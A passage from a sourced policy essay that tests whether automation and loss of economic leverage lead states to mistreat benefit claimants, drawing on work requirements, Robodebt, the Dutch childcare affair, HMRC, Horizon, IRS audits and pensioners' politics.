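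The Medicaid rule makes more allowance for local unemployment, since states may excuse people in counties where it is high. But it counts unpaid community service the same as a job, and CMS values both at $24.84 an hour. CMS also says the requirement could help people "escape isolation and dependency". An automated state could keep such a rule almost unchanged, with volunteering and classes in place of employment.

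### What the requirements have done so far

Arkansas tried a Medicaid work requirement in 2018. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge ended the scheme the following year, according to GoodRx's *How to meet the new Medicaid work requirement* (2026), which adds that the state later restored it. Akin's *Work requirement deadlines strain state capability* (2026) reports that the scheme did not meaningfully increase employment. KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* partly explains why. In research cited by the CBO, many participants did not know about the requirement or found it too hard to document their compliance.

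Official forecasts for the national scheme also show many people losing coverage over paperwork. CMS projects that enrolment will be 2.3 million lower in 2027 and between 3.1 and 3.3 million lower in later years. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, compares this with a CBO estimate of about 5 million a year after 2028. CMS expects about 15% of people in the expanded programme to lose coverage, about 9% for not meeting the requirement and about 6% for failing to prove that they met it or qualified for an exception. CMS did not use Arkansas's results in these estimates, because it considered the earlier schemes too different.

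By November 2026, the national scheme was behind schedule. States were due to start by 1 January 2027, but the Associated Press' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* reports that the administration is letting them wait until July before they deny anyone coverage. About a dozen have said they will wait, and the rest have until 11 December to decide. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirements.

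Nebraska introduced its work requirement early, in May. Among people subject to it who were due for renewal in July and August, more than nine in ten qualified, most of them because the state could find their wages or other details in existing databases. Of the 533 people whose coverage the state refused to renew, only 43 had failed the work requirement. The other 490 had not sent in the information needed to decide, and nobody knows how many of them were working. So far, Nebraska has removed a much smaller share of people than CMS expects nationally. But new enrolments were about 25% lower than expected, and applications had not fallen as much. Morgan Henderson, the economist who made that comparison, suspects that overstretched staff are taking longer to process applications.

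Food aid has shrunk faster than forecasters expected. The number of people on SNAP fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a drop of 14%. The work rules may have contributed, but the same law also removed some immigrants from the programme. Arizona lost about half of its participants, which state officials blame on their own difficulties in applying the new requirements.

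These results fit rationing better than a plan to supply employers with workers. The CBO expects the Medicaid requirement to save the federal government $326 billion over ten years, and KFF notes that the CBO earlier predicted no meaningful effect on how many members have jobs. The saving comes mainly from insuring fewer people. The requirement also has a punitive element. People who lose Medicaid for failing it can't get the usual tax credits towards private insurance, according to KFF findings in Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Hit 43 States by Jan. 1*.

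Still, this is weaker evidence against Piven than it may seem. Arkansas's scheme was short, and it threatened health insurance, which a healthy person can do without for a while, whereas the 1996 reform threatened the cash that mothers used for rent. Employment figures could also miss an effect on claimants who already have jobs. A cook who works 25 hours a week in a diner and has Medicaid already meets the requirement, so she isn't counted among the people who found work. But if her manager cuts her pay or changes her shifts, she now has to consider that she could lose her health insurance if she quits. This benefits her employer even if the requirement moves no one into work.

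How much the employer gains depends on the state's rules. The cook could quit and spend several months looking for something better if her state required only one qualifying month in six. If it required 80 hours every month, she would need another job, a course or a volunteer post almost at once.

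## How automated benefit systems have treated claimants

Robodebt, which Solenoid_Entity also cites, is the best-documented case for step 2, the claim that states treat claimants badly when they automate benefits. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the scheme to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former claimants, many of whom owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 950,000 government documents.

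### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefits fall as a person's fortnightly earnings rise, so claimants report those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits office. The tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid a worker over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they differed and the claimant didn't explain why, it divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the claimant's real earnings.

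An invented example with simplified rules shows what could go wrong. Suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight, and claimants can earn $150 before it falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar. A casual worker earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly reports that she earned nothing, and receives the full $550.

A claimant correctly receives $550 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights she is out of work, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports that she earned $20,800 for the year, and the software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, at $800 each. Someone earning $800 a fortnight would be entitled to only $225, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $325 for every fortnight she was out of work. The debt comes to $4,225, which a 10% penalty raises to $4,647.50.

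Centrelink spread Deanna Amato's half-year of wages over a full year, according to an article in The Conversation by Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy. Errors from this averaging usually went against the claimant, because people tend to claim when they are earning less than their average. Whiteford notes that governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. Claimants who took such work often had uneven earnings, so averaging gave wrong results.

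### Proving a debt wrong

Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to review someone's file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, asking the employer for details. Robodebt moved this work to claimants, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves.

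Many claimants could not provide the payslips they needed. Reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Officials had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use a website, which sometimes crashed. The Canberra Times reported from the hearings that anyone who didn't reply within 21 days automatically received a debt. Former claimants had often moved house and never saw the letter. Others went online and confirmed their yearly total, which was correct, without any warning that the department would then average it.

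The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. The department collected the money by making deductions from people's current benefits, seizing tax refunds and using debt collectors. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, the minister who dealt with the aftermath, put the number of victims at 433,000, according to The New Daily (2023). Some of them had been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones or how much they owed. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands for repayment, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

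### Five years of warnings

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for benefits law. Both had reason to doubt it before it began. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) includes these warnings:

| When | Who gave the warning | What they found or said | What followed |
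|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual calculation | Work on the scheme continued |
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to cabinet |
| December 2016 | Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities | Averaging produced wrong debts | The minister fixed some technical problems but kept averaging |
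| March 2017 | A tribunal member | Averaging was unlawful because it was not enough evidence of a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | The law did not permit averaging of this kind | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors | The claimant in a current court case had good prospects | Officials took months to ask the Solicitor-General |
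| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The scheme ran for almost five years after the first legal warning. The commission thought that ministers should have abandoned or drastically changed it at the start of 2017, when newspapers were reporting many cases of people with false debts. Ministers kept it for nearly three more years, until two claimants went to court.

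Much of the delay was deliberate. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints against the government. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others. Mark Withnell misled officers at Social Services while they prepared the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions would be inadmissible at a criminal trial.

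### Staff who objected

Some of the clearest warnings about Robodebt came from staff who handled the cases. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the new process did not give staff the information they needed to check a debt. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, who did not engage with her concerns. A statement on the Department of Social Services' page *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her as saying "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". She retired in mid-2017, and The Canberra Times reports that she thought the public service was callously indifferent to the people it served.

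Tenille Collins, a more senior official, authorized staff in December 2016 to switch off the automatic debts for people who hadn't replied, and they stayed off until late 2017. Collins told the commission that when she admitted this to Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, Golightly screamed at her for about an hour. According to SBS, a separate public service inquiry found that intimidating leaders had made employees feel unable to raise risks. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some of those who felt silenced left altogether.

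Robodebt suggests that officials' power to refuse an order, which AI might remove, gives claimants some protection, but not much. Collins could stop one automatic step for most of a year, but neither she nor Taylor could stop the income averaging. In a more automated office, there might be nobody in Taylor's job to notice that the debts were wrong.

Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, asked for the Centrelink files of claimants who had appeared in critical news stories. His former media adviser testified that details from personal files then went to journalists to "correct the record", according to The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023). The commission called Tudge's use of claimants' information an abuse of power.

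### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax office pays an allowance in advance to parents who use registered childcare, and the parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had to repay the whole allowance. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered €8,000. If the parents had receipts for only €1,500 of their own €2,000, the office could demand all €8,000 back. It also accused thousands of parents of fraud, often over small mistakes or a missing signature, and refused many of them a manageable repayment plan.

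In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software helped choose the victims by giving applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined those with high scores. But the all-or-nothing rule, which could make parents repay their whole allowance over a small error, came from people's interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

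About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. Those the state recognizes as victims receive at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, the state had paid them a little over €1.7 billion, an average of €40,400 each, which implies about 42,000 recognized families. It had also finished nearly all the full assessments of their cases.

Parents who lost more than this can claim for further damage. Work on those claims was still going on in March 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The government aims to compensate every parent financially by the end of 2027, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. In late 2025, Ergin, an opposition MP, said that thousands of victims were still waiting. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible, replied that every recognized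 parent had already received an initial payment (Ergin and Palmen, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). As a lawyer at the tax office in 2017, Palmen had warned that it was treating parents unlawfully, but her superiors ignored her.

Under both Robodebt and the Dutch system, claimants bore the consequences of mistakes. A missing payslip or receipt counted against the claimant, even if the state could have obtained the information more easily. Neither government changed course when the first victims complained, and each relied on the approval of an outside body, the Ombudsman in Australia and the courts in the Netherlands. Both governments also started out suspicious of claimants. Australian ministers talked about fraud, although the commission heard that there was very little of it, and this made people with false debts look like cheats making excuses.

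The Dutch childcare allowance affair is an awkward precedent for citizens without economic leverage. Parents generally had to be working, studying or looking for work to get the allowance, so many victims were harmed even though they had jobs and paid tax.

### Automated schemes that helped

Two scandals are not enough to establish how automated systems usually treat people, because inquiries investigate serious failures, not payments that arrive on time. In one milder case, Nebraska's database checks spared most people the paperwork of the Medicaid work requirement.

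Other governments have used databases to find people who qualify for benefits but do not receive them. Portugal offers poor households a discount on electricity, but in the past few applied for it. In 2016 the government began matching tax and benefit records with energy companies' records and applying the discount automatically. The number of households receiving it rose from under 200,000 to more than 700,000. In the United States, schools must give free meals to children whose families receive food aid. States match the food aid rolls with lists of pupils, and by the mid-2010s they were enrolling about nine in ten of these children without an application from their parents.

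Automation also made emergency payments fast. In April 2020, about two weeks after Congress approved the money, the US tax agency began paying up to $1,200 to each adult, using bank details from earlier tax returns. By the end of May it had made about 160 million payments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported that almost 1.1 million payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to dead people. That was less than 1% of the total, and the government initially bore the cost. The system worked less well for people too poor to file a tax return, many of whom had to register. That September, the agency wrote to about 9 million people who might have missed out.

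These schemes are easier to run well than unemployment benefits. The electricity discount and the school meals depended on facts that another office had already checked, and the pandemic payment had few conditions. None required working out what a casual worker had earned in a particular fortnight five years earlier. They are still counterexamples to the strong form of step 2, in which automation by itself leads to bad treatment.

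### Separating the software from the policy

Robodebt went through several versions, so the same rule can be compared with more and less automation. In 2015, before the online system existed, employees handled the cases and still averaged income when people didn't reply. In 2017, the department restored a manual step before averaging, but 52% to 66% of debts in later years still involved averaging. An employee applying the rule by hand would have reached the same $4,225 for the casual worker. The false debts and the requirement that claimants disprove them therefore came mainly from the rule rather than the automation.

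The software itself caused some harms. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. It also removed the conversation in which an officer might have learned that someone had worked only half the year.

Automation contributed most by making the policy look affordable. Under the old reviews, an officer had to handle every file, so small or doubtful debts were not worth pursuing. The plan for Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches over three years, and it would produce large savings only if staff had to handle hardly any of them. But so many people needed help that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers. A government with better software might avoid that cost. It could then pursue every doubtful debt, however small, and the expense of dealing with wrongly accused people would no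 longer be a reason to stop.

Centrelink could use the same kind of information to prevent mistakes. Since December 2020, it has been able to fill in claimants' earnings from the reports that employers file each payday, so people can check a figure instead of working it out. The royal commission recommended that departments using automated decisions explain them in plain language, publish the rules and give people a clear way to challenge the result. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says the government has accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Those safeguards would have made Robodebt easier to challenge, but a government could still publish an unfair rule and apply it correctly.

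## Whether weakness explains the treatment

In Robodebt and the Dutch affair, governments harmed people with little power, but neither case shows that they did so because those people had little power. Step 3 of the argument needs a comparison with people who had more economic leverage and faced a similar system. If leverage protects people, we should expect governments either to leave the group with more leverage alone or to correct their mistakes faster when that group complains.

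Nobody has run an experiment to test whether weakness explains how claimants are treated. Four cases come fairly close: two from tax offices, one from the British Post Office and one from American tax audits.

### Old tax debts in Australia

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) puts a debt "on hold" when chasing it would cost more than it is worth. The debt still exists, and the ATO can deduct it from a later tax refund. It stopped doing this automatically during the pandemic and started again in June 2022, according to Accounting Times' *ATO should find admin fix to ‘invisible’ debts-on-hold*. Some people then lost refunds to debts they had never heard of, and told the tax ombudsman (IGTO) that they could not pay their rent. The ombudsman's office explained in its *IGoT News Special Edition* (2024) that these debts had not appeared in taxpayers' online accounts.

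In 2023 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) wrote to people about debts it had put on hold. Brownlee's *ATO's debts on hold campaign prompts new IGTO guidance* puts the number of letters at tens of thousands, while SmartCompany's *ATO, government agencies urged to keep "people at the centre"* says hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses received one. The press called the campaign "robotax". By February 2024, a few months after the main wave of letters, the ATO had stopped recovering any debt it had put on hold before 2017. Robodebt, by contrast, continued for almost three years after newspapers began to report false debts.

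The two agencies also treated the law differently. Under Robodebt, officials kept collecting money they had no legal right to collect. The tax office says the law requires it to offset old debts, and in May 2024 the government announced a change to give it a choice. According to the ATO's *Debts placed on hold before 1 January 2017*, Parliament had not passed that change as of August 2025, but the tax office was already choosing not to offset the debts.

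Step 3 predicts this, but there are other possible reasons. The tax debts were generally real, whereas many Robodebt debts were not. The ATO also gave up little by stopping, since it had already decided these debts were not worth chasing, while ministers were counting on Robodebt for large savings. The royal commission on Robodebt had also reported in July 2023, so tax officials knew how that scheme had ended.

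The relief covers individuals, small businesses and non-profits, and excludes the groups with the most leverage, namely multinationals, other large businesses and wealthy groups. One would expect the reverse if governments mainly try to please the owners of mobile assets, as Bates and Lien's model suggests. The ATO also did not become lenient in general. It still offsets debts that it put on hold in 2017 or later, and the ombudsman called its conduct "disappointing" because it had not applied the lessons of a 2009 report, according to Accounting Times' *ATO needlessly elected to withhold refund to vulnerable taxpayer*.

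### British parents and flight records

Child benefit in the United Kingdom goes to about 6.9 million families, whether or not the parents work, though high earners must repay some or all of it. Many recipients have jobs and pay tax, so they are a useful comparison with people on unemployment benefit.

In August 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using airline data on a large scale to look for parents who had moved abroad. The data included people who had booked a flight but not taken it, and missed the return of people who had flown out and come home by ferry or across the Irish border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family cancelled a trip to Portugal in 2023 because of a serious illness. She received a letter about the trip two years later.

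HMRC suspended 23,794 claims before asking the parents for evidence. Most parents may have received a form with more than 70 questions. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that 59% of the parents were eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. Another 38% were ineligible, and the rest of the cases were still open. HMRC said its staff, not software, had made the decisions to suspend.

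By mid-October it was clear that something had gone wrong, and MPs from several parties complained. Parliament's Treasury Committee later called HMRC "cavalier", according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud*. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October, apologized, and let parents confirm by telephone that they lived in the country. It had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and by the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases in which it found the parent eligible. Since March 2026 it has given parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments. Compensation totalled only £3,200, shared among 51 people.

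An earlier pilot in 2024 caused no national scandal, even though HMRC used the same kind of data to suspend 3,656 claims and 1,411 of those parents turned out to be eligible. HMRC considered the pilot a success because its other child benefit checks were wrong about half the time.

By 2025, HMRC had wrongly suspended about ten times as many people and had dropped a check of payroll records. In the pilot, that check had ruled out people with continuing jobs in Britain before HMRC suspended anyone's payments. The uproar may have come from the larger number of victims or from the thousands of ordinary employees now among them. The second explanation would fit step 3, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

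The payroll check also shows that a job can protect someone by creating records. HMRC could restore an employee's payment without asking her anything, because her employer had been reporting her wages. A self-employed plumber might work the same hours and pay the same tax, but he would have to prove that he lived in Britain because the payroll system would not include him. Leverage can't explain that difference. The employee would lose this protection if she lost her job, even if the government had never feared a strike.

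### People who ran post offices

The Horizon scandal is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with step 3. Self-employed people called subpostmasters run most British post offices, often together with a shop. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system that sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office made subpostmasters cover the shortfalls and accused many of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. Some went to prison and others went bankrupt.

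*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later, in December 2019, the High Court ruled in a lawsuit brought by 555 subpostmasters that the software had not been reliable. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in April 2021. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, after a television drama made the case famous.

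The subpostmasters employed staff and paid tax, and the Post Office could not run its branches without people like them. They still fared worse than most victims of Robodebt, and waited much longer.

A defender of step 3 could reply that subpostmasters had leverage only as a group. If one closed her branch, she lost her income and perhaps her savings, while the Post Office lost one branch out of thousands. Many said the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so they had no reason to look for allies. Their federation might have organized them, but the High Court found that it was not independent of the Post Office. This reply is reasonable, but it also applies to most taxpayers and employees. If only organized leverage protects people, many citizens already lack that protection and would lose less to AI than step 4 assumes.

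### American tax-credit audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) adds to the incomes of Americans with low or moderate earnings. Only people with income from work can claim it, so its recipients, like many of the Dutch parents, were working when the state pursued them.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 19% of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014, but that in recent years about 40% or more of audits of individuals have been of claimants. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts nearly all its audits of claimants by post. In about two-thirds of them, it holds back the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, it generally refuses the credit.

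The audit rate for millionaires fell by 61% between 2010 and 2018, according to a study cited in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the audit rate in 2014 spiked among people with almost no income, at about 1.2%. Excluding audits that checked eligibility for the credit, the rate was about 0.7%.

Here the better-placed group did escape. The IRS has said it lacks the staff to examine complicated returns. A rich taxpayer's affairs take a skilled examiner a long time, and her lawyers can prolong the examination. The cost of making someone pay, *k* in the tax strike described earlier, is high for her and low for a cleaner whose refund the IRS already holds. Being expensive to pursue gives her a kind of leverage. If AI made complicated returns cheap to check, rich taxpayers could lose some of that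 leverage too.

Race matters as well. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Among people claiming the EITC, the ratio was still 2.9 to 4.4. They used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then checked their method against voter records from North Carolina, where many voters had stated their race.

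The software had no data on race, so the researchers examined what it was designed to find. In an invented example, a woman claims a credit for a niece who lived with her for five months, when the rule requires more than six, and receives $3,000 too much. A contractor hides most of his income, which saves him $6,000 in tax and gets him a $2,000 credit. He has cost the government $8,000, but a program that counts only wrongly paid credits will rank the woman first. The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants concentrated on wrongly paid credits. Black claimants were more likely to break the rules about children, while the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

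When Elzayn and colleagues simulated a program that looked for all unpaid tax, it selected Black claimants less often than others. It also found more unpaid tax, but each audit cost more. The emphasis on auditing people who claim the credit goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to save the credit from Republican cuts. The IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023 and promised fewer postal audits of people claiming such credits.

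### Whether the methods spread

These cases can also test Dorothy's warning that what officials try on claimants will reach everyone else. Horizon partly fits the warning, because it began in the mid-1990s as a joint project with the benefits department, which wanted to pay claimants by swipe card and reduce fraud. The department withdrew in 1999, and the Post Office kept the rest of the system. So a project meant partly to police claimants ended up ruining shopkeepers. But the card never got beyond a trial, and the accounting software that did the damage had not been used on claimants first.

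The Australian Taxation Office's (ATO's) practice of reviving old debts, nicknamed "robotax", did not come from Robodebt, since the ombudsman had already criticized it in 2009. Mondaq's *The ATO’s Firmer Approach To Small Business Debt Collection* reports that the ATO's contacts with small businesses over debt rose from 4.1 million in 2018–19 to 17 million in 2024–25, while the debt itself roughly doubled. In November 2026, *ATO’s ‘robo-tax ain’t going to go away’* (Santhebennur, 2026) reported complaints about "aggressive" collection and said that the ATO had recently paused another letter campaign, this time about employers' pension contributions. Business owners are under some of the same pressure as welfare claimants, but it seems to have developed inside the tax office.

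HMRC's practice of stopping payments first did spread, but only from one group of benefit recipients to a larger one. HMRC had used it in small checks before applying it to more than 20,000 families. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays means-tested benefits, is considering using the same travel data, so the method could next be applied to poorer claimants, after better-off parents have already suffered from it and helped to improve it.

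There is little sign that heavy checking has spread in America. Tax credit claimants have faced it for more than 25 years, and it has not reached millionaires. Together, the cases support Dorothy's warning only weakly. They fit better with Eubanks's later view that surveillance covers everybody but is heaviest for the poor.

### Other explanations

If stigma were the main cause, officials would treat people well while the public respected them and badly once the public suspected them of cheating. This fits the subpostmasters, many of whom were trusted in their villages until the Post Office called them thieves. Their case also suggests that anyone can acquire the stigma, because the accusation creates it. Parents on child benefit were harder to portray as cheats once newspapers had found families who had simply returned home through Dublin.

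If race and migration status explained the treatment, people with similar jobs and incomes would be treated differently. The American audits show such a gap, and the Dutch risk score used citizenship. But race and migration status can't be the whole explanation, because Robodebt's averaging could produce a false debt for anyone with uneven earnings, and Horizon's errors did not depend on a subpostmaster's background.

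A lack of legal help should mainly delay correction. Robodebt and Horizon both lasted until victims with lawyers took them to court, although the two tax offices changed course without losing a major case. Poor data should instead lead to mistakes about people with untidy records, such as casual workers in Australia and the self-employed in Britain. That explains who gets hurt, but not why some agencies admit a mistake in weeks and others deny it for years.

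Pressure to save money explains more of the evidence than any of these. Agencies under that pressure would pursue whoever is cheapest to pursue, and would be slow to stop when they have a lot to lose by stopping. The IRS chose postal audits. HMRC expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, and dropped the payroll check because it lacked experienced staff. Robodebt's savings were already in the budget. The Post Office could not have admitted that Horizon was unreliable without putting hundreds of convictions in doubt. The ATO had little to lose, and it corrected itself quickly.

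This explanation overlaps with weakness, because people who can't afford an accountant or a lawyer are cheap to pursue. But being unable to afford professional help is different from having no labour or tax to withhold. Subpostmasters and American cleaners had both and were still cheap to pursue. When victims in these cases won, they did so through judges, journalists, MPs and ombudsmen, not by going on strike or refusing to pay tax.

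| Case | Victims' economic leverage | Treatment | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Low for most, though many had casual jobs | False debts, which claimants had to disprove | Almost 3 years after press reports |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Moderate: most were working parents | Repayment of whole allowances, accusations of fraud | More than 2½ years from an internal warning to the court's change of mind |
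| Australian tax debts | Mixed: individuals and small businesses | Lost refunds, usually for real debts | A few months after the main letters, for older debts only |
| UK child benefit | Mixed: many had jobs | Suspended payments | 2 to 4 weeks, but no outcry over the 2024 pilot |
| Horizon | Moderate as a group, low individually | Demands for money, bankruptcy, prison | 10 years from press reports to the main ruling, 15 to the mass overturning of convictions |
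| US tax-credit audits | Low to moderate: all had earnings | Frozen refunds, far more audits for Black taxpayers | About 4 years from researchers' first suspicions to a promise of change |

Six cases are too few to measure how much leverage matters, especially when they differ in so many other ways. The two fastest corrections are also recent, and both came after a famous scandal in the same country, so those governments may have learned to back down sooner. The selection of cases is also biased, because when an agency decides to leave a powerful group alone, there are no victims and usually no inquiry. Leverage could therefore be protecting many people in ways that go unrecorded. The fall in audits of millionaires is a rare case where the missing enforcement is visible.

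The cases rule out the strongest version of step 3, because being economically useful did not protect subpostmasters or Dutch parents. The cases are still compatible with a weaker version, in which leverage is one of several things that deter mistreatment.

A better test would compare how long employees and people without jobs waited for the same agency to correct the same mistake. HMRC's suspensions in 2025 were almost ideal for this, but HMRC told the National Audit Office that it could not calculate how long parents had waited to get their money back.

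## Pensioners and the power of the vote

Most pensioners do no paid work, so they can't strike, and many get most of their income from the state. Yet most rich countries treat them much better than unemployed people, so economic weakness alone isn't enough to bring bad treatment.

Matt Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy for the American magazine *The Argument*, thinks existing welfare states should calm fears about AI. His essay *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), which the magazine republished in September as *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already know how to deal with mass unemployment. They can pay generous unemployment benefits, fund child allowances and healthcare that don't depend on having a job, and take more of the economy into public ownership. Americans already go from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year.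 John Thomason, the editor who introduced the September version, adds that most Americans have no job at any given time, many of them children, retired people or full-time carers.

So a rich country can support a majority who don't work, but as Thomason says, that doesn't mean it will choose to. Today's non-workers live alongside many workers, who have economic leverage and are often their parents or children. Many people who lose a job find another, so employees have reason to vote for benefits they may soon need themselves. If automation permanently ended most jobs, non-workers would lose both of these sources of support. Pensioners are the best group to study to learn what might replace them.

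### Better treatment from the same governments

Australia funds both its age pension and its unemployment benefit from general taxation, and both are means-tested and don't depend on past contributions, so the two are easy to compare. At the rates set in September 2025, a single pensioner could get $1,178.70 a fortnight including supplements, and a single unemployed person without children could get $793.60, about two-thirds as much. In the mid-1990s, unemployment benefit was roughly nine-tenths of the pension. The gap grew without any government cutting unemployment benefit, because pensions keep up with wages when wages rise faster than prices, while unemployment benefit follows prices alone. Two special increases to unemployment benefit since 2021 have not made up the difference.

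British governments made a similar choice more openly. From 2016 to 2020 they froze most working-age benefits but raised the state pension every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest.

In July 2024 a new Labour government limited the winter fuel payment in England and Wales to pensioners on means-tested benefits. The payment, £200 or £300 a year towards heating, had gone to nearly every pensioner household, and the number of recipients fell from more than 10 million to about 1.5 million. Voters complained to Labour MPs, and the party did badly in the local elections of May 2025. In June, after one winter, the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about nine million people. By contrast, the rule that denied most poor families extra benefit for a third child began in 2017, and no government announced its end until November 2025.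 By then it cost a family about £3,500 a year for each extra child.

Working-age claimants sometimes win too. In July 2025 Labour MPs forced the government to drop a plan to tighten the rules for the main disability benefit, although it still halved a health-related payment for most new claimants of Universal Credit. Many of the pensioners who fought to keep their heating payments owned homes and paid income tax on private pensions, so they had more resources for a political fight than most people on benefits.

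### How a pension created voters

The obvious reason for governments to fear older people is that they vote a lot. But in the 1950s, when Social Security paid modest pensions to only some older Americans, older people took part in politics less than younger people did, according to *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Andrea Campbell. By the early 1980s, they voted, donated to campaigns and contacted officials more than younger people did.

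Social Security itself did much to make older Americans politically active, as Campbell explains in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. It gave them money, free time and a visible stake in what the government did. It also gave them a common identity, which parties and lobby groups could appeal to. When the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees in 1981, older people sent Congress a surge of letters, and the administration soon gave up.

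Campbell also found that dependence could make people more politically active. In 1992 the poorest 40% of older Americans got more than 80% of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18%. In *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002), Campbell reports that poorer seniors were the most likely to have complained to an official about their Social Security payments, even though political activity usually rises with income. Kulveit and colleagues expect dependence on state payments to weaken citizens, but in this case it gave them a reason to speak up.

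The evidence for this is thin, though. It comes from 235 seniors in a 1990 survey, and even among the poorest, the estimated chance of having complained in the previous five years was at most about 6%. Some who complained may have been trying to fix a problem with their own payment rather than defend the programme.

Older people's later voting habits also cannot explain why the programme began. Campaigners for federal help in the mid-1930s included the Townsend clubs, which were a movement for old-age pensions, and labour unions, whose members could strike. Pensioners may therefore owe part of their position to workers' leverage, even if votes now protect it. If so, their example is less encouraging for people who would have to win a new payment after most jobs had gone.

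### What recipients learn about government

American family welfare seems to have had the opposite effect on its recipients. In *Lessons of welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss compared two groups with little labour to withhold. One received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash programme for poor families that the 1996 reform replaced. The other received Social Security Disability Insurance, a contributory benefit for people who can no longer work.

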